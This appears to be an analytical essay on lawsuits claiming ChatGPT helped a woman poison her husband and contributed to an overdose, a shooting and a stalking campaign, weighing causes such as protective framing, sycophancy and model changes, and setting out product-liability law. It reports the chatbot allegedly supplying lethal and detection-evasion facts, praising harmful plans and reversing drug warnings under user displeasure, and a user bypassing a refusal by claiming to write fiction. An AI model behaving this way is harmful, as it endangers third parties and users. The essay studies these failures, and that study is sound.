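Protective framing alone could explain some of the reported answers. A poisons helpline would answer a woman who wrote that her husband might be poisoning her with a garden plant and asked whether the plant was dangerous. GPT-4o might well do the same in its first reply in a new conversation. Adam Raine's parents say that he got past a refusal in one message by claiming to be building a character.

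A safe answer could have left out the fatal amount, which a woman in danger doesn't need. OpenAI later trained GPT-5 to focus on the safety of its answers rather than the user's motives. If GPT-4o had mainly learned to help or refuse users based on their apparent motives, a convincing story could have got the woman the whole answer.

ChatGPT also reportedly praised Cheryl Gates's reason for asking about autopsies. The praise is sycophantic, but the danger came from the information, which a curt model might also have given her if it treated her story as true.

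If protective framing was the main cause, ChatGPT should have answered questions framed that way about as readily at turn 1 as at turn 200, and refused similar questions without that framing. Investigators could look for cases where ChatGPT refused a question, then answered it when the user asked again and mentioned her husband. Several such cases would be strong evidence for this explanation, though a single one could be chance.

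Protective framing can't explain the "personalized plan" for a murder that Law360 quotes from the complaint, because a request to plan a killing isn't innocent even if the person making it is afraid.

### GPT-4o or GPT-5?

Gates blames GPT-4o, but GPT-5 may have written many of the replies. Police date the alleged research from 8 July to 29 September 2025, as does FOX 7 Austin's *Wife charged with attempted murder after allegedly lacing husband's drink with poison* (2025). OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on 7 August, so 54 of those 84 days came after the switch.

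| Period in 2025 | ChatGPT's default model | Alleged events |
|---|---|---|
| 24–29 April | GPT-4o, including the update that OpenAI withdrew | None reported |
| 30 April–6 August | GPT-4o, probably the March version | Research begins on 8 July, first poisoning on 12 July |
| 7 August–29 September | GPT-5, though paying users could choose GPT-4o again by 12 August | Second poisoning on 18 August, research ends on 29 September |

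OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update ten weeks before the alleged research began. Even in July, when GPT-4o was the default, some replies on a free account could have come from a smaller model, because ChatGPT switched free users to one after they reached a usage limit.

If GPT-5 produced the later answers, Gates would have to show that GPT-5 was defective too, or limit his claim to about a month of earlier conversations. That month includes the first alleged poisoning. The second came 11 days after the switch to GPT-5, although an answer from July could still have contributed to it.

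Investigators should be able to settle most of this from the logs. An exported ChatGPT conversation normally labels each reply with the model that wrote it. The label doesn't distinguish one version of GPT-4o from another, so investigators would also need the dates and OpenAI's internal update records. Old threads are harder to interpret because GPT-5 took over threads that GPT-4o had begun. A bad reply from GPT-5 in such a thread might be partly due to the pages of GPT-4o's text above it.

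A model change would leave a different pattern from safety that weakens as a conversation gets longer. If OpenAI changed the model, replies should change in every thread at about the same date, including new ones. If length is the cause, each new thread should start out safe and get worse. It could therefore be fairly easy to tell the two causes apart in a log with many threads, but perhaps not in a single long thread that ran through August.

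### The Samuel Nelson case

Another family's case centres on the change of model. Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, say he was following ChatGPT's advice about drugs, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. They sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 12 May 2026.

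The parents filed a screenshot from 9 April 2024 in which ChatGPT refused to answer their son's questions about recreational drugs, PPC Land (2026) reported. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May. The parents allege that the new model worked under different rules, because OpenAI's Model Spec required it to inform people about subjects such as drug use without trying to change their minds. They accuse OpenAI of knowingly weakening its safeguards, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*.

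If they are right, the main cause was a policy decision rather than flattery or the length of the conversation. A model that follows a rule against lecturing drug users would give much the same answer in a new thread.

The dates support this less strongly than the family suggests. PPC Land's earliest dated example of a detailed drug answer is from 1 December 2024, nearly eight months after the refusal. Gizmodo describes a slower change, with a refusal in the autumn of 2023 and advice that became frequent over time. Other things changed too. In June 2024 ChatGPT's memory recorded his drug problem, and his ChatGPT use grew from a few dozen messages a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month before his death. He may also have learned how to phrase questions so that ChatGPT would answer them.

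The model version also can't explain everything in his last conversation. His parents say ChatGPT warned him that mixing certain drugs could stop a person's breathing, then recommended a dangerous mixture later in the same chat. GPT-4o presumably wrote both replies. His parents also allege that ChatGPT quickly reversed its advice when he showed even mild displeasure, which is sycophancy. They allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o too small a context window as well, so earlier warnings dropped out. Perhaps the new model was generally more likely to discuss drugs, and the conversation determined how far it went on a particular day.

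Gates has no known counterpart to the April 2024 refusal, since nobody has reported that his wife put the same questions to an older model. The closest equivalent is the switch to GPT-5. If she asked a question in July and again in September in similar words, and GPT-5 wrote the second reply, the two replies would form a small before-and-after test.

### Warning signs in separate threads

ChatGPT could also have failed because nothing connected the questions. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that for every 1,000 people who sincerely tell ChatGPT they fear being poisoned, one other person tells the same story while planning a poisoning. Both groups are equally likely to ask whether a plant is toxic, so that question doesn't help distinguish them. But the poisoners are 20 times as likely to ask what an autopsy would detect, and 50 times as likely to ask which shops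 sell a poison.

If all three questions come in one thread, the odds that the user is a poisoner are

(1 × 20 × 50) : 1,000 = 1 : 1,

or 50 per cent. If each comes in its own thread with no memory between them, the autopsy question implies a probability of about 2 per cent and the question about shops about 5 per cent. A model could reasonably answer at 2 per cent and would be reckless to answer at 50. The calculation treats the questions as independent pieces of evidence. They probably overlap somewhat, which would make the combined evidence weaker, but still far stronger than any one question.

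If this explanation is right, the logs should show the worrying questions scattered across threads, with little in ChatGPT's memory to connect them. If the questions all came in one thread, close enough together to fit in the context window, the model had enough information to connect them and the explanation fails.

Connecting the warning signs better might not have been enough. ChatGPT's memory contained a note that Nelson had a serious drug problem, and ChatGPT allegedly kept advising him about drugs. Jane Doe, whose former boyfriend allegedly stalked her with GPT-4o's help, says that OpenAI deactivated his account and that a member of its safety team restored it the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". In both cases the warning signs were already in one place, but the model in the first case and the reviewer in the second didn't respond to them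 properly.

### Had she already decided?

The explanation most favourable to OpenAI is that Cheryl Gates had already decided to poison her husband and could have found the facts elsewhere. Investigators said in October 2025 that she had used ChatGPT "and other online tools", according to NTD. If she had found the same facts through a search engine before asking ChatGPT, its answers would have added little.

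Complete logs would show who introduced each idea. If she first mentioned poison, named the substances and asked how to avoid detection, while ChatGPT only supplied facts, the plan was largely hers. If she complained about her marriage and ChatGPT was the first to suggest harming her husband, Gates would have a much stronger case. He alleges that ChatGPT "encouraged" the attempt as well as helping with it, and she could not have gotten that encouragement by looking up the facts elsewhere.

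Investigators could compare the handwritten note with ChatGPT's replies and the other pages she had visited to help determine whether she had relied on ChatGPT. Matching correct facts would prove little, because many sources contain them. An unusual mistake that appeared in both the note and a ChatGPT reply would be much better evidence.

Even when information is public, people might not gather it without help. Jane Doe makes this argument about the clinical-looking reports that her former boyfriend spread among her friends, family and clients. She says he could not have produced so many so quickly without GPT-4o, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Someone with a vague wish to hurt a spouse might give up after an hour of reading toxicology pages, but carry on if a chatbot supplied the information and expressed approval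 of the plan. No one knows how often that happens.

### Replaying the questions

The best test would be to ask the same model the same question, such as the one about autopsies, many times in different contexts, with and without the story about the husband. The rates in the table are invented, and show how often each explanation would predict unsafe answers if it were the only cause. The recipe thread is as long as the original thread.

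| Context | Model answers anyone | Protective framing | Length | Agreement in the thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, new thread | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Question with story, new thread | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Question with story, long recipe thread | 60% | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Original thread | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Real results would be less tidy because the causes can combine. For example, if the rates were 5, 25, 30 and 60 per cent, the story and the original conversation would both matter a good deal, but length by itself would hardly matter.

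Another version would keep the user's messages from the original thread but replace ChatGPT's agreeable replies with neutral ones. If the rate stayed at 60 per cent, her own account of her husband would have been enough to produce the unsafe answer. If it fell to 10 per cent, ChatGPT's earlier agreement had helped produce that answer, which would be the most direct evidence for Gates's claim about an echo chamber. Repeating the whole experiment with the August version of GPT-5 would test how much the model version mattered.

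One replay of each would be almost worthless, because the model picks its words partly by chance. If two contexts have true rates of *p₁* and *p₂*, and researchers run each *n* times, the standard error of the difference they measure is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

If the true rates are 10 and 20 per cent, the standard error of the difference with 20 runs of each is about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point difference. The standard error falls to 5 points with 100 runs of each and to 2.5 with 400, and 400 runs are enough to detect the difference reliably. Even 300 runs without an unsafe answer would not rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent.

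The graders should not know which context a reply came from, because reading the angry thread above it might lead them to judge the reply more harshly. They should also agree in advance on what counts as unsafe, and keep the replies sealed, because some might contain usable advice on poisoning.

Outsiders can't run this experiment properly. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, as IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* notes, and the API version behaved differently from the one in ChatGPT. A faithful replay needs the exact version, the system prompt in force that day, and whatever ChatGPT's memory had added to the conversation. OpenAI presumably still has most of this, but Gates would need its agreement or a court order. Courts have ordered large disclosures from OpenAI before, including 20 million anonymized conversations in a copyright case in November 2025, according to PPC Land.

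### Proving a defect

The replay could explain why ChatGPT answered as it did, but Gates would still have to show that the cause legally counts as a defect. Nelson's parents sue over defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Edelson PC pleads the same four claims for the Raines, and Gates's nine causes of action probably include them too. A negligence plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability a company can owe damages for a defective product even if the company was careful.

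As a bystander, Gates could rely on *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a case about a car that swerved into oncoming traffic. California's Supreme Court held that people hurt by a defective product can sue even if they never bought or used it. But Gates lives in North Carolina and says he fell ill there. Unlike most states, North Carolina doesn't recognize strict liability for products. OpenAI could ask the San Francisco court to apply North Carolina law, under which Gates would have to prove negligence.

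If California law applies, there are two tests for a design defect, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Consumers surely don't expect a chatbot to help plan a murder, but courts reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that a language model is too complicated to judge that way.

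Under the second test, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits, including whether a safer design was feasible and what users would have lost with it. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused his injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This helps plaintiffs who have no access to the company's records.

Gates's chances under the second test depend on why ChatGPT answered. If sycophancy was the cause, he can cite OpenAI's account of rewarding replies that users liked and the less sycophantic model it released a month after the alleged research began. Since 1974, California's Supreme Court has let plaintiffs in strict liability cases use a maker's later improvements as evidence.

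Gates would find it harder to present protective framing as a defect. Any chatbot that helps people who fear being poisoned will sometimes help a liar, and a jury might accept that risk. Gates could reply that ChatGPT could have told a frightened woman to call a poisons helpline without telling her how much was fatal. If the problem was that nothing connected her conversations, he could cite the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in 2026. OpenAI could answer that the technique was not ready in July 2025.

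A failure-to-warn claim requires a risk that the company knew or could have known about at the time. OpenAI's admission about long conversations shows that it knew about that risk by 26 August 2025. But Cheryl Gates, not her husband, would have seen a warning on the screen, so he would have to persuade a jury that reading it would have changed what she did. Someone who wanted help with a poisoning would be very unlikely to stop because ChatGPT's safeguards were unreliable. A woman who believed what ChatGPT told her about her husband might have paid attention, although a warning banner about sycophancy had no effect on people's judgments in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

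### Causation and another person's crime

To prove causation, Gates has to show that someone put a drug in his drink and that the drug made him ill. He also has to connect the drugging to something ChatGPT wrote, and show that a chatbot without the defect would not have written it. California courts ask whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and normally it isn't one if the same harm would have happened without the defect.

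The replay experiment could help with the link between the defect and the answer. If GPT-4o gives an unsafe answer in a share *p* of replays, and a reasonably safe alternative does so in a share *q*, then the share of GPT-4o's unsafe answers that the alternative would have prevented is roughly

(p − q) / p.

If GPT-4o's rate is 60 per cent and the alternative's is 15 per cent, there is a 75 per cent chance that the defect explains the answer. If the rates are 60 and 40 per cent, the chance is only 33 per cent. A civil plaintiff has to show that his claim is more likely true than not, so on this evidence alone GPT-4o's rate would have to be more than twice the alternative's.

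That calculation doesn't help with the drink. Gates faces a lower standard of proof than the prosecutors did, but he has the same shortage of physical and medical evidence. Investigators cited that shortage as a key reason for the dismissal, according to the radio station 102.5 The Lake. He may find it easier to prove that discovering the note distressed him, although courts are often wary of awarding damages for distress without a physical injury.

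Jurors usually decide each part of a claim separately. Suppose a juror thought it 70 per cent likely that a drug made Gates ill, 70 per cent likely that ChatGPT's advice contributed, and 70 per cent likely that a defect produced the advice. Each would meet the more-likely-than-not standard, but if the three were independent, the chance that all were true would be 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. OpenAI's lawyers will probably want jurors to consider the three parts together, while Gates's lawyers will probably want them considered one at a time.

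Even if Gates proves every link, OpenAI can argue that his wife's alleged crime was a superseding cause, a later act so independent that it relieves the company of liability. Deliberate crimes often have this effect, but not when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct dangerous. A hotel that leaves the lock on a guest's door broken can't escape liability just because the burglar was a criminal, since the lock is meant to keep burglars out. Gates can make the same argument about refusals. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for help with violence because it expects some users to make them.

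OpenAI could answer that expecting crime in general is different from expecting this particular crime. Altman has acknowledged that GPT-4o could be too agreeable and could make things worse for people in "fragile psychiatric situations", according to Newser's *ChatGPT Now Accused of Aiding a Murder*. The admission helps Gates if his wife was deluded, but it concerns harm to users, not harm to other people.

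Gates therefore has a reason to describe his wife as someone ChatGPT misled. The more calculating she seems, the more plausible it is that she would have acted without ChatGPT's encouragement. OpenAI has the opposite incentive. She is not a defendant, but California juries can assign part of the fault to someone outside the case, and OpenAI would then owe only its own share of the damages for pain and distress.

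### OpenAI's defences in the Florida shooting cases

OpenAI has already faced claims that ChatGPT helped one person attack others. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on his choice of weapon and on where and when he could find the most victims, according to Fortune (2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued in May 2026. Madison Askins filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) in federal court that July, alleging that ChatGPT "actively assisted and encouraged" the shooting. In August, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026).

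The shooting took place a week before OpenAI began releasing the update it later withdrew, so the update can't explain the answers Ikner allegedly received.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". That defence suits neutral answers about a campus, but it would be harder to use against Gates, because in the reply that Daily Pioneer quotes, ChatGPT also approves of the user's reason for asking. OpenAI could still say that ChatGPT was approving of the user protecting herself.

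OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit over the FSU shooting, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no obligation to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The duty at issue in that suit is to alert a potential victim or the police, which is separate from the duty to put warnings on a product.

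California recognized such a duty for psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), after a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and then did. Extending the duty from therapists to chatbot companies would be a large step. But Gates's case is closer to *Tarasoff* than the Florida victims' is, because his wife's messages were allegedly about one identifiable man, whereas Ikner's alleged questions concerned whoever was on campus. Gates would still need to show that OpenAI knew or should have known what his wife was planning, not just that her messages to its model revealed it.

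#### Speech or product

OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A widow suing over the Florida shooting has told the court that the amendment can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Plaintiffs have a much harder task if a chatbot's replies are treated as expression than if the chatbot is treated as a product. Product liability law is well developed, and some consider it "highly punitive", according to a George Mason University (2026) presentation on chatbot liability.

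Courts reached different results in two older cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. A man had hired someone to murder his former wife and their son, and the killer followed the manual.

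Like the case Gates describes, the second case involves an estranged spouse, written instructions and a victim who never read them. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI will not concede that, and Gates would have to argue that ChatGPT's reply to one person about a particular husband is more like an accomplice's help than a book.

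The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after using another company's chatbot. A federal trial judge let product liability claims about the app's design go ahead and was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Politico journalist Aaron Mak, quoted by George Mason University, called it AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". The judge ruled before any evidence had come in, and the decision doesn't bind a California court.

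Since 1 January 2026, California has barred companies that developed an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to PPC Land. The wording that Nelson's parents quote doesn't stop OpenAI from blaming a human user, which it did in the Raine case and will presumably do here.

#### Rulings and the California proceeding

Some of the litigation is still about which court should hear a case. In September 2026, a federal judge sent the State of Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

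California courts are coordinating a group of suits against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. In such a proceeding, one judge handles the pretrial questions the cases share, such as what evidence the company must produce, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. In one suit filed as related to the proceeding, a man named Hebert alleges that GPT-4o gave him instructions during a lockdown crisis at his home in May 2025. He makes six claims, including the same four about design and warnings, according to Tech Observer.

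Many of the California suits concern harm to the person who was using ChatGPT. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) explains, for example, that the plaintiffs in *Shamblin v. OpenAI* blame GPT-4o for a 23-year-old user's mental illness and suicide. A ruling in such a case that ChatGPT is a product, or that OpenAI must hand over its test results, would also help Gates. But it would not settle whether ChatGPT can be a legal cause of an injury when another person's crime came in between. The suit by Suzanne Adams's estate raises that question more directly, because the user was her son, who killed her.
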